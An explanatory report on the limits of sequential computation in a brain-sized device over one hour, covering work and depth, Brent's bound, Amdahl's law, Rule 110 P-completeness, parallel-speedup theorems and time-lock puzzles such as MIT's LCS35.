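# How many sequential steps can a brain-sized device compute in one hour?

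## Sequential steps, total work and the one-hour question

In a sequential computation, each operation needs the result of the one before it. Most large computations run faster on more processors because they have many independent parts, but a sequential chain has no independent parts to divide among processors. The number of sequential steps a machine can finish in a given time can therefore be far smaller than the total number of operations it can perform. The question of how many sequential steps a device with the mass and volume of a human brain can compute in one hour involves complexity theory (the branch of computer science that studies how many steps problems need), physics, and a dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether it matters how a machine arrives at its answers.

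Suppose two jobs each have a million steps, so a clerk doing one step a second needs eleven and a half days for either. The first job is to check a million separate sums, such as whether 348 + 271 makes 619. A million clerks could do this in one second, ignoring the time it takes to hand out the sheets. The second job is to apply a scrambling rule to a number, then apply it to the result, and so on a million times. The rule is a fixed recipe that turns any number into another with no visible pattern. Extra clerks can't speed up this job, because each application needs the result of the one before it.

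A *sequential step* is an operation that cannot start without the result of the previous one. *Total work* is the number of operations a computation performs, whether in sequence or in parallel, and *depth* is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Both jobs have a total work of one million operations, but the sums have a depth of 1 and the scrambling has a depth of one million.

### Depth belongs to the method

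Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *CME 323*, the notes to a Stanford course on distributed algorithms, represent a computation as a diagram with one dot per operation and an arrow wherever one operation needs another's output. Total work is then the number of dots, and depth is the number of layers, since dots in the same layer do not depend on one another. (Textbooks also call depth the span or the critical path length, as the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* notes.)

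Their main example is addition. A program that adds a list of numbers by keeping a running total forms a chain, because each addition needs the previous sum. For a million numbers, the depth is about a million. Another program can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on, halving the list each round and finishing in 20 rounds. The total work is still 999,999 additions. So a long chain in one program doesn't prove that the problem needs one. Sometimes a single step can even replace a repeated operation, since adding 7 to a number a million times is the same as adding 7,000,000 once.

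Such discoveries can take decades. In June 2026, five researchers posted a very shallow method for bipartite matching, the problem of pairing off two groups when only some pairs are acceptable. According to *Bipartite matching is in NC!* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), whether such a method existed had been an open question since the 1980s.

Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020), in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World*, studied an idealised scrambling rule whose outputs are random strings that a computer can learn only by asking for them. They proved that a computer with one round of questions too few will almost certainly fail to reach the end of the chain, even if it is a quantum computer and asks a great many questions in each round. This is because each value in the chain stays hidden until the round that produces it, and a guess has a negligible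 chance of being right. For a chain of a million applications with 512-bit outputs, and a computer that asks a million questions per round and performs a trillion operations in all, their formula gives a chance of success below one in a trillion. The proof does not carry over to real scrambling rules, which are short public programs and not random tables. Cryptographers believe that the good ones behave the same way, but nobody has proved it.

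Applying a scrambling rule once is itself a small computation with its own work and depth, and a designer can run parts of it in parallel. A count of sequential steps therefore means little unless we know whether a step is the flip of a switch, an arithmetic operation, or a whole round of scrambling.

### Brent's bound

Work and depth between them nearly settle how long a computation takes. Write W for total work, D for depth and p for the number of processors, and let every operation take one unit of time. The running time can never be less than D, since the longest chain has to run from end to end. Nor can it be less than W/p, since p processors do at most p operations per unit of time. In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a sensible schedule gets close to these floors:

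max(D, W/p) ≤ running time ≤ D + (W − D)/p

To prove the bound, we sort the operations into D layers so that no operation depends on another in the same layer. With p processors, a layer of s operations takes s/p rounds, rounded up, which is at most (s + p − 1)/p. The layer sizes sum to W, so all D layers together take at most (W + D(p − 1))/p rounds, which equals D + (W − D)/p. People often quote the slightly looser bound W/p + D.

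Suppose a job consists of a million operations and its longest chain is 1,000 steps. The bound gives these running times:

| Processors | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Up to about a thousand processors, ten times the hardware gives roughly ten times the speed. Beyond that, the chain of sequential steps determines most of the running time, and more hardware adds almost no speed. The largest possible parallel speedup, the factor by which running time falls when processors are added, is W/D, which here is 1,000. For the scrambling job, W and D are both a million, so the largest speedup is 1.

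The widest gap in the table is a factor of two, at 1,000 processors. No job can have a wider gap, because the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger. San José State University's *More Multithreaded algorithms* shows that a scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run comes within a factor of two of the best possible schedule. A cleverer scheduler can therefore at most halve the running time, and doing much better requires a different method with less work or less depth.

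This analysis overestimates the machine's speed because Brent ignored the time needed to fetch data and pass results between processors, which corresponds to handing out the sheets in the clerks' example. In a physical device, these delays lengthen every sequential step whose result has to travel.

### Amdahl's law

A rougher version of the same idea is older and better known. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 5 of those minutes go on a part that is strictly sequential. The other 95 minutes divide perfectly among however many processors there are. Ten processors need 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 minutes, which is 6.9 times faster than one. A hundred need 5.95 minutes (16.8 times faster) and a thousand need about 5.1 (19.6 times faster). Since the 5 minutes never shrink, the job never runs more than 20 times faster, whatever anyone spends on it. In general, if a fraction s of the one-processor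 time is sequential, then N processors take s + (1 − s)/N of that time, and

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the speedup approaches 1/s. This is Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 paper that contains no equations. Its author, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went on data management, or housekeeping. This share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. That would leave between 13% and 20% of the job sequential, so he put the maximum speed at five to seven times that of a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel machines was wasted unless sequential speed rose nearly as fast.

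Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, in simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The sequential fractions were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The reported speedups exceeded this limit because the jobs had grown. Gustafson argued that scientists who get a bigger machine usually keep the running time about the same and run a bigger problem, for instance with a finer grid, and that almost all of the added work is parallel.

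Gustafson was right about how people use computers, and Amdahl's formula still holds because it concerns a job of fixed size. But Gustafson's argument doesn't help with chains of sequential steps. The one-hour question fixes the time and enlarges the problem, as he proposed, but it enlarges the chain, which more processors cannot speed up. The same difficulty arises with one item on his list of things users enlarge, the number of time steps in a simulation. Simulations usually compute a fluid's state at one moment from its state the moment before, so extra time steps lengthen the chain as well as add work.

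Changes in hardware have made the distinction between total work and sequential steps more important. Zadeh and Santucci recall that processor clock speeds used to double every few years, until they reached about 3 gigahertz and chips could not shed heat any faster. Manufacturers then put many processors on a chip instead of making each one faster. This increased the total work a machine can do in an hour far more than the number of sequential steps it can compute.

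### The reference device

The *reference device* is any physical system of 1.4 kilograms and 1.3 litres, roughly the mass and volume of a human brain, that runs for one hour (3,600 seconds). It may be a brain, a block of silicon or something nobody knows how to build. This report defines it as a standard for comparison, using elements of work that others did for different purposes.

The hour comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Block limited the conversation to what a typist could type in an hour or less, but remarked that his argument didn't depend on the hour. The method of fixing a mass and a volume and asking what the laws of physics allow comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which uses one kilogram in one litre,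 about the size of a laptop.

The brain measurements used here are round numbers. *Mean Brain Weight among Autopsy Cases at the Department of Forensic Medicine* found an average brain weight of 1,272 grams in 394 autopsies, and 1,372 grams among people aged 21 to 30, so 1.4 kilograms is a little heavy even for a young adult. *A Heavy Brain*, a medical note from 1882, gives the brain's average density as 1.036 times that of water, and the reference device is about 4% denser than that. At the brain's density, 1.4 kilograms would fill 1.35 litres. Neither discrepancy matters for order-of-magnitude estimates.

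The question sets a one-hour limit because, without a deadline, a chain of steps can grow to any length, and a device's speed limits only how fast it grows. A device ten times slower than another finishes the same chain in ten hours instead of one. If ten hours is acceptable, the difference in speed doesn't affect what either can compute.

The device's size has to be fixed because enough hardware can sometimes reduce a computation's depth, the number of sequential steps it needs. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the contrast between wide and deep problems with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, but each blank in a hard one depends on others, so a hard puzzle may take as much computing as many easy ones and yet gain far less from extra processors. There are only about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids,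 and a machine with that many processors could test them all at once, so their claim that no algorithm can shortcut the hard puzzle is too strong if taken literally. But such a machine would be too large to fit in a country. Liu and colleagues themselves note that one can often make a computation shallower by making it exponentially wider, and that the width soon becomes impractical. A limit of 1.4 kilograms and 1.3 litres rules such machines out. It also caps the energy and the memory, which in Lloyd's analysis govern how fast a device can compute and how much it can store.

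Preparation is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose everyone knows that the scrambling job will start from one of the million numbers with at most six digits. Someone could spend years beforehand working out where each number ends up and load the answers into the device, which would then get the result of a million-step chain by looking up one entry in a list. Block's machine works this way, with everything stored before the questioner begins. If the starting number may have forty digits, the list needs 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in 1.4 kilograms of any material, so the device can't store it. The hour therefore begins when the device receives its input, and the device may use earlier results only if they fit inside it.

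## Predicting a cellular automaton, and what complexity theory has proved about shortcuts

Cryptographers design scrambling rules to hide every pattern, so it is no great surprise that nobody knows how to skip ahead in one. Rule 110 is a far simpler chain, and theorists have proved more about it. It is a *cellular automaton*: a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change together. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the whole rule is a list of eight entries, which LifeWiki's *Rule 110* sets out:

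| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110. Starting from a single 1, the first seven updates give these rows:

```
row 0   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3   0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4   0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
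row 5   0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
row 6   0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
row 7   1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

The 0 near the end of row 3, for example, sits under 111.

The value of one cell in row T depends on three cells in the row above, five in the row above that, and eventually 2T + 1 cells in the starting row. The cells to compute form a triangle, whose rows of 1, 3, 5 and so on add up to T². For a million rows, the total work is a trillion updates and the depth is a million. Two million processors, one for each cell in the widest row, would finish in a million rounds. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives the general result that looking t steps ahead on a d-dimensional grid takes about t^(d+1) steps on one processor and t steps in parallel.

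Some rules have a much shallower method than this obvious one. Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 when its two neighbours differ and to 0 when they agree. After two rows, a cell depends in the same way on the cells two places to its left and right, because the cell in the middle is counted twice and cancels out. After four rows it depends on the cells four places away, and the same pattern holds for every power of two. A million is a sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps cover a million rows. Rule 90 looks just as sequential as Rule 110 when run by hand, but nobody has found a trick of this kind for Rule 110.

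### P, NC and the circuit value problem

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the computing resources they need grow with the length of the input, n. A yes-or-no problem is in *P* if a computer can solve it in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Rule 110 prediction is in P, since the input is a starting row of 2T + 1 cells and T² updates are enough. A problem is in *NC* if a network of logic gates can solve it with the number of gates no larger than a fixed power of n and the depth no larger than a fixed power of log n. Adding a list of numbers in pairs is the standard example. Liu and colleagues use a class called TC, which also allows gates that output the majority of their inputs. When the depth can be any fixed power of log n, TC and NC contain the same problems.

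These classes describe how the resources needed grow with input size, so they can mislead about any particular input. For an input of a million bits, (log n)⁵ is about three million, so a method of that depth would be in NC and still take longer than a chain with one step per bit.

Everything in NC is also in P, because a single processor can work through the gates one at a time. Nobody knows whether P contains anything more, but most theorists believe it does. The extra problems would be the *inherently sequential* ones.

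Theorists can still identify the likeliest candidates. In the circuit value problem, the input is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates with 0s and 1s on its input wires, and the task is to find the output. One pass through the diagram solves it, so the problem is in P. Any other computation in P also translates into such a diagram. Each row of bits holds the computer's whole memory at one step, and the gates between one row and the next carry out that step. The same pattern of gates repeats for every step, so a very shallow network can produce the diagram. A very shallow method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, by translating the computation into a diagram and then evaluating it.

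Richard Ladner proved this in 1975, and theorists call a problem with this property *P-complete*. If P is larger than NC, no P-complete problem is in NC.

### What Neary and Woods proved

A Rule 110 cell becomes 1 if its centre and right cells differ, or if its centre is 1 and its left is 0. A few logic gates can compute this rule, so a run of T rows can be written as a circuit, and predicting it is a special case of the circuit value problem. Some special cases are easy, such as Rule 90. To prove that Rule 110 is as hard as the general case, one has to show how to encode any computer's run in a starting row.

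Matthew Cook had already shown that Rule 110 can simulate any computer. His construction used a cyclic tag system, a device that reads symbols off the front of a string and adds others at the end, and the simulation took exponentially many rows. At that rate, 100 steps of a computer could need something like 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and the starting row would be too long to write down. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) cut the overhead from exponential to polynomial. Neary (2008) attributes the improvement to a faster simulation of computers by cyclic tag systems. The polynomial overhead implies that predicting T rows of Rule 110 is P-complete.

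The ability to imitate any computer isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, although Liu and colleagues argue from it that finding a cell in a later row of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) constructs automata that can run any program but can't do so efficiently, assuming that P is larger than a class called NL, which lies inside NC. The proof for Rule 110 also depends on the speed of the imitation, which was Neary and Woods's contribution.

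A P-complete prediction problem can still have large shortcuts. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that are deliberately slow, taking, for example, n³ rows to simulate n steps of a computer. Predicting them is still P-complete. But a million rows of such an automaton simulate only 100 steps of the computer, and someone who knew how the starting row had been set up could compute just those steps. If P is larger than NC, P-completeness rules out a depth that grows like a power of log T, but it doesn't rule out a depth of √T or T/100.

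### AI-found proofs in 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so older claims that something is unproved need checking. The 2026 result most closely related to NC came in June. It is a shallow method for bipartite matching that needs no random bits, which puts the problem in NC. Aaronson recalls that Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani found a shallow method in the 1980s, but it needed random bits and succeeded only with high probability. Nobody had shown matching to be P-complete, so the new result has no consequences for Rule 110.

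In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps. The new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*. That still grows faster than any power of n, and it measures total work, not depth. Earlier the same month OpenAI had released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof that random bits add nothing to computations with very little memory, which were already known to be in NC. Aaronson pointed out that P ≠ NP and other central conjectures were missing from the release.

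In November Anthropic's model Claude proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it through the permanent, whose formula is that of a matrix's determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Gaussian elimination computes determinants quickly, but the proof shows that no circuit of additions and multiplications computes permanents with polynomially many operations. This result also concerns total work rather than depth. On depth, Leslie Valiant and three colleagues showed in 1983 that any reasonably small circuit for a polynomial of moderate degree has a very shallow equivalent. Theorists expect the opposite for ordinary computation. No announcement up to early December 2026 appears to have settled whether P is larger than NC.

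### A table that skips 26 rows

One shortcut for Rule 110 works whatever the answer. Influence travels at most one cell per row, so in a block of 3k neighbouring cells, nothing outside the block can reach the middle k cells within k rows. A table computed in advance can therefore list what those middle cells will be k rows later for each of the 8^k possible blocks. For k = 2, the entry for 001111 is 10. Cells two to seven of row 4 above are 001111, and two rows further down the middle two are 10. A machine that looks up overlapping blocks all along the row at once advances k rows per lookup.

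The table needs k × 8^k bits:

| Rows per lookup (k) | Blocks to store | Table size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 8 | 17 million | 1.3 × 10⁸ (17 megabytes) |
| 26 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 27 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |

A lookup table can advance Rule 110 by k rows at a time if it stores the resulting k cells for every window of 3k cells. At k = 1 the table is the rule itself. If the reference device is made of silicon, it contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at one bit per atom it has room for the k = 26 table but not the k = 27 table. Computing a million rows would then take 38,462 successive lookups. A smaller table, which stores one cell for each window of 2k + 1 cells, needs 2^(2k+1) bits and reaches k = 41, but it requires a separate lookup for every cell. Either table can also omit some windows. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the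 predictability of complex systems* identifies strings of cells that Rule 110 never produces, so they can occur only in the starting row.

None of this changes the rate of growth. Each extra row multiplies the size of the 3k-cell table by a little more than eight. A table with one bit for every atom in the Earth, about 10⁵⁰ bits, would skip only 53 rows.

Such a table saves time only if a lookup is faster than the updates it replaces. Two layers of two-input gates compute one row of Rule 110, so 26 rows take 52 layers. Finding one entry among 8²⁶ with two-way switches takes 78 switches in sequence, one for each bit of the block. Counting only gates, the giant table is slower than plain updating, and a signal also needs time to cross it. The table also takes up about a quarter of the device's atoms. A table saves time when it is small enough for a lookup to be about as quick as one update,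 as the 17-megabyte table might be in a processor's fast memory.

### A speedup for every computation

Lookup tables work well for Rule 110 because influence spreads slowly along its row. In an arbitrary circuit of two-input gates, a gate can depend on 2^d values d layers back, so skipping d layers takes a table of 2^(2^d) bits. The reference device could hold such a table for d = 6 but not for d = 7.

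One speedup nonetheless applies to all computations. In 1985 Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that a parallel machine can do any T-step computation in roughly T/log T steps. Ryan Williams describes the strategy behind such theorems in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025). It splits the diagram of which steps depend on which into an earlier and a later half, then chooses between two tactics according to how many results pass from one to the other. If only a few do, the machine runs the later half for every possible combination of those results while it runs the earlier half, then keeps the version that turns out to be right. If three bits pass between the halves, it must run eight versions, and if twenty do, about a million.

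The number of gates needed grows exponentially with T/log T. For a chain of only 1,000 steps, T/log T is about 100, so the number of gates is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, ignoring constant factors. That is tens of thousands of times the number of atoms in the reference device, and the speedup would be only tenfold.

Dymond and Tompa asked what only a polynomial number of processors could do. Two decades later, Williams showed in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* that this many processors could achieve the same T/log T. He used circuits whose OR gates can take any number of inputs, and he counted each gate as a single step, much as a lookup is counted in the table trick. A polynomial number can also be very large. With T = 10¹³, even T² processors would outnumber the atoms in the device.

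All these methods gain a factor of about log T, which is 20 for a million steps and 50 for 10¹⁵. Williams lists as an open question whether any general method can reach T^(1−ε) parallel steps for some fixed ε above zero, such as T^0.99. That would be a much larger gain for long enough chains. Nobody has proved it impossible for ordinary computations, but Blocki, Lee and Zhou proved it impossible for their idealised scrambling rule.

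### Why Williams's 2025 theorem saves memory and not time

The main result of Williams's 2025 paper is that any computation taking T steps on a multitape Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer that keeps its data on tapes) needs only about √(T log T) cells of memory. This saves memory but does not speed up the computation. The previous best bound, T/log T, had stood for 50 years. A run of a trillion steps might write on a trillion cells, and Williams's method would repeat it using about six million, ignoring constants.

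The method cuts the run into blocks of b steps. To compute a block, it needs the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of the few stretches of tape the block reads, as earlier blocks left them. An ordinary machine keeps all of this in memory, but Williams's simulation discards it and recomputes it when needed. Recomputing one block requires recomputing the earlier blocks it depends on, and so on back to the start, which forms a tree with about T/b levels. An algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 evaluates such trees by reusing the same working memory at every level. The total memory is about b cells for the current block plus (T/b) × log b for tracking the position in the tree, and the two terms are equal when b is about √(T log T).

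The simulation is slow because it recomputes the same blocks over and over, and the Cook–Mertz algorithm takes about 2^b steps for each evaluation of a block. In the trillion-step example, 2^b has nearly two million digits.

An older theorem shows that a computation using S bits of memory can finish in about S² parallel steps on exponentially large hardware. The machine tries every possible halfway state, checks both halves of the computation at once, and splits each half again in the same way. Williams's theorem gives S = √(T log T), so it falls just short of a speedup: S² is T log T, which is more than the T steps needed to run the chain directly. Williams notes that a memory bound of T^(1/2−ε) would reduce the parallel time to T^(1−2ε).

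### Is physical simulation sequential?

Liu and colleagues extend the argument about Rule 110 to physics. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made only of billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls. If balls can run any program, predicting where they will be is at least as hard as predicting what a program will output. Liu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm for predicting general physical systems can only work step by step. They assume that positions have limited precision, and with unlimited precision the problem is even harder.

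Proofs for particular models support the comparison. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that prediction is P-complete for two standard models of particles that hop along a grid and collide. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* shows how to lay out any circuit of AND and OR gates in the starting pattern of an automaton whose cells take the majority state of their neighbourhood. The difficulty of prediction can depend on how the cells are arranged. When the cells' states can change in only one direction, prediction along a line is always in NL, and so easy in parallel. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) proves that prediction becomes P-complete when a majority rule of this kind is extended to two dimensions.

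"Step by step" is still too strong, because it assumes that P is larger than NC and ignores the logarithmic speedups that exist even if it is. The lattice gas paper's lower bound on the parallel time for t steps is only about √t, and even that depends on a further unproved assumption, that some problems in P gain no speedup by a power of t. The paper therefore doesn't rule out computing a million steps of a lattice gas in a few thousand parallel steps. Liu and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like a long chain of dependent steps, also wrongly classes running totals and Rule 90 as probably serial.

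They concede several limits. Their classification depends on the unproved belief about P and NC. Their arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most practical instances. The billiard-ball computer needs its balls and walls in exactly the right places, which seldom happens in nature. For problems harder than P, the obstacle may be the amount of work rather than its depth. They also apply their hypothesis to mathematical questions and to language models, whose depth is fixed for each pass through the network. But a school arithmetic problem takes only a few steps, so a theorem about ever-longer chains has little bearing on it.

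They also concede that parallel computing may speed up an approximate answer when it cannot speed up the exact one. The coarse-graining paper merged neighbouring cells of Rule 110 into larger ones and found coarse features that are easy to predict, though its authors call some of them trivial. Physics has more useful examples. An engineer can work out the pressure in a tank of gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without following any molecule. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for predicting which half of the tank a particular molecule will be in one second from now.

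## Time-lock puzzles, which are built to resist parallel computers

A *time-lock puzzle* hides a message behind a chain of steps that, unlike Rule 110 or a tank of gas, was designed to be hard to predict. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. Their examples include a sealed auction bid and a diary meant to stay shut for fifty years.

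Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation that extra computers would not shorten, and compared it to pregnancy, which two women cannot finish in four and a half months. They rejected the obvious method of encrypting the message with a short key, so that a computer trying every key would find the right one in about the intended time. Each key can be tried separately, so a thousand computers would search a thousand times faster. The search time is also only an average, since a lucky searcher finds the key early.

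### Ten squarings and a secret shortcut

Their computation is repeated squaring modulo N. The solver squares a number, divides by N, keeps only the remainder, and does the same to the result, t times in all. With N = 77, a starting number of 2 and t = 10, the results are:

| Squaring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

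The third squaring, for instance, is 16 × 16 = 256, which is 3 × 77 with 25 left over. The answer to the puzzle is 16.

The puzzle's maker can find the answer faster because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and by a theorem of Euler's, the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every 60 exponents. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so 2¹⁰²⁴ has the same remainder as 2⁴ when divided by 77, which is 16.

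For a real puzzle, N is the product of two secret primes hundreds of digits long. The maker encrypts the message with an ordinary key, adds the puzzle's answer to the key, publishes the sum and erases the primes. If N has 2,048 bits and t is 80 trillion, the shortcut takes roughly 2,100 squarings. To use it, anyone else would first need the number that corresponds to 60, and Rivest and colleagues note that computing this number from N is provably as hard as factoring N.

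A second weakness of the small example is that its results repeat every four squarings, so a solver who noticed this could skip most of the squarings. With large random primes, the cycle is almost certainly far too long for a solver to reach a repeat. Rivest and colleagues mention that the maker could choose primes that guarantee a long cycle, but they consider this unnecessary.

### What can run in parallel

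Much of the work in a single squaring can be done in parallel. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* describes a circuit that cuts a 1,024-bit number into 64 pieces of 16 bits and computes all 4,096 products of two pieces at the same time. Only 2,080 of these products are distinct, because the order of the two pieces doesn't change the result. The circuit then adds the products in a tree, much as a program adds a list of numbers in pairs.

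Carrying is awkward because one carry can ripple through a whole number, as in 999,999 + 1. The circuit gives each piece a spare bit, so a carry moves no further than the neighbouring piece. To find the remainder, it uses a precomputed table of the remainders that the high bits leave. *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation* (Mert, Ozturk and Savas, 2020) gives circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number's length.

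Each squaring must finish before the next can start, because every piece of its result goes into the new products. A modest table can skip rows in Rule 110 because influence spreads only one cell per row. But squaring mixes the whole number at once, and a table covering every possible 2,048-bit input would need about 2²⁰⁴⁸ entries.

A solver can put off taking remainders, but the number then doubles in length with each squaring. Starting from 2, the first ten squarings need no computation, since 2¹⁰²⁴ in binary is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. After 85 squarings without a remainder, the number has more bits than a silicon reference device has atoms. Combining a few squarings before each remainder may save a little time but would need many more gates.

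All this makes a large shortcut look unlikely, but Rivest and colleagues wrote only that the process "seems" sequential. Proving that it is sequential would be a major result, because it would also show that P is larger than NC.

### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule that was to stay shut until somebody solved LCS35, a puzzle Ron Rivest had designed to take another 35 years. The puzzle is to perform 79,685,186,856,218 successive squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number.

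Rivest chose that figure by forecasting how fast computers would become. He recalled in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that the estimate for 1999 was 3,000 squarings a second in Java. He assumed speeds would grow 22% a year until 2012, a factor of 13 in all, and 7.5% a year after that, another factor of five. On this schedule, a solver who always had the newest machine would have finished about 7% of the work by 2012.

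Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. He used an ordinary Intel Core i7-6700 processor and a free arithmetic library, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, and ran the computation on a single core, according to Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. It took three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL, but three years and three months according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019).

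Less than a month later, a team called Cryptophage also finished, after about two months of computing. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, and a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. They averaged roughly 65 nanoseconds per squaring, about twenty times faster than Fabrot, because they did more of each squaring in parallel.

Fabrot averaged 720,000 to 780,000 squarings a second, more than ten times the rates implied by Rivest's growth forecast, which were 53,000 in 2016 and 66,000 in 2019. In the original notice, Rivest had expected chips to reach 10 gigahertz by 2012, and they never came close. Squaring was still faster than he forecast because, as he told MIT, the resources needed for one squaring fell much more than he had predicted.

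Fabrot and Cryptophage both computed all 80 trillion squarings, and neither bypassed the chain by factoring N. Using a thousand machines like Fabrot's would have been no faster than using one.

Rivest and colleagues had also assumed that consumers' machines would be within a small constant factor of the fastest that a large intelligence agency could buy. This looks about right for general-purpose machines. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) timed 2,048-bit squarings on nine laptops and servers, and the fastest was only 3.2 times as fast as the slowest. Special hardware can be much faster, as Cryptophage's twentyfold gain shows.

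Rivest's replacement puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 72 quadrillion, with a 3,072-bit modulus, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* predicts that it will remain unsolved for at least 15 years. Solving it in exactly 15 years would require averaging one squaring every 6.6 nanoseconds, ten times faster than Cryptophage squared smaller numbers.

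### How many squarings fit in an hour?

In late 2019 an industry group, the VDF Alliance, ran a contest for the fastest squaring of 1,024-bit numbers on an FPGA. Eric Pearson's design took 25.2 nanoseconds. The rules in Supranational's *Contest Judging* called for running the leading designs for about a billion squarings on rented hardware, so this was not just an estimate. Pearson's design used more than twice the circuitry of Jane Street's entry, which took 46 nanoseconds, but was less than twice as fast.

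The shortest published delay appears to be 21.21 nanoseconds, for a 1,024-bit modular multiplier in *Low-Latency Modular Exponentiation for FPGAs* (Langhammer, Gribok and Pasca, 2022). A chip made only for squaring should be faster than an FPGA. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design*, a plan for a 2,048-bit chip, gives a tentative target delay of "2 ns?".

| Hardware | Number length | Time per squaring | Squarings in an hour |
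|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot's processor core | 2,048 bits | about 1,300 ns | 2.8 billion |
| Apple M1 Pro laptop chip | 2,048 bits | 1,180 ns | 3.0 billion |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 2,048 bits | about 65 ns | 55 billion |
| Pearson's FPGA | 1,024 bits | 25.2 ns | 143 billion |
| Langhammer and colleagues' FPGA | 1,024 bits | 21.2 ns | 170 billion |
| Supranational's target (not built) | 2,048 bits | 2 ns | 1.8 trillion |

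In one hour, Cryptophage's hardware can do less than a thousandth of the squarings in LCS35. At one nanosecond per squaring, a device could do 3.6 trillion squarings in an hour and would need 22 hours to solve the puzzle. To solve it in one hour, a device would have to finish each squaring in 45 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The largest possible number of sequential steps is higher than these figures, because each squaring passes through many layers of gates.

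### Verifiable delay functions

Only someone who knows the primes can quickly check an answer to the 1996 puzzle, and everyone else has to repeat the squarings. A *verifiable delay function* takes a prescribed number of sequential steps to compute, according to *Low-Latency Design and Implementation of the Squaring in Class Groups* (2023), but anyone can check the result quickly. MIT CSAIL calls LCS35 an example, but this uses the term loosely because the quick check requires the secret primes.

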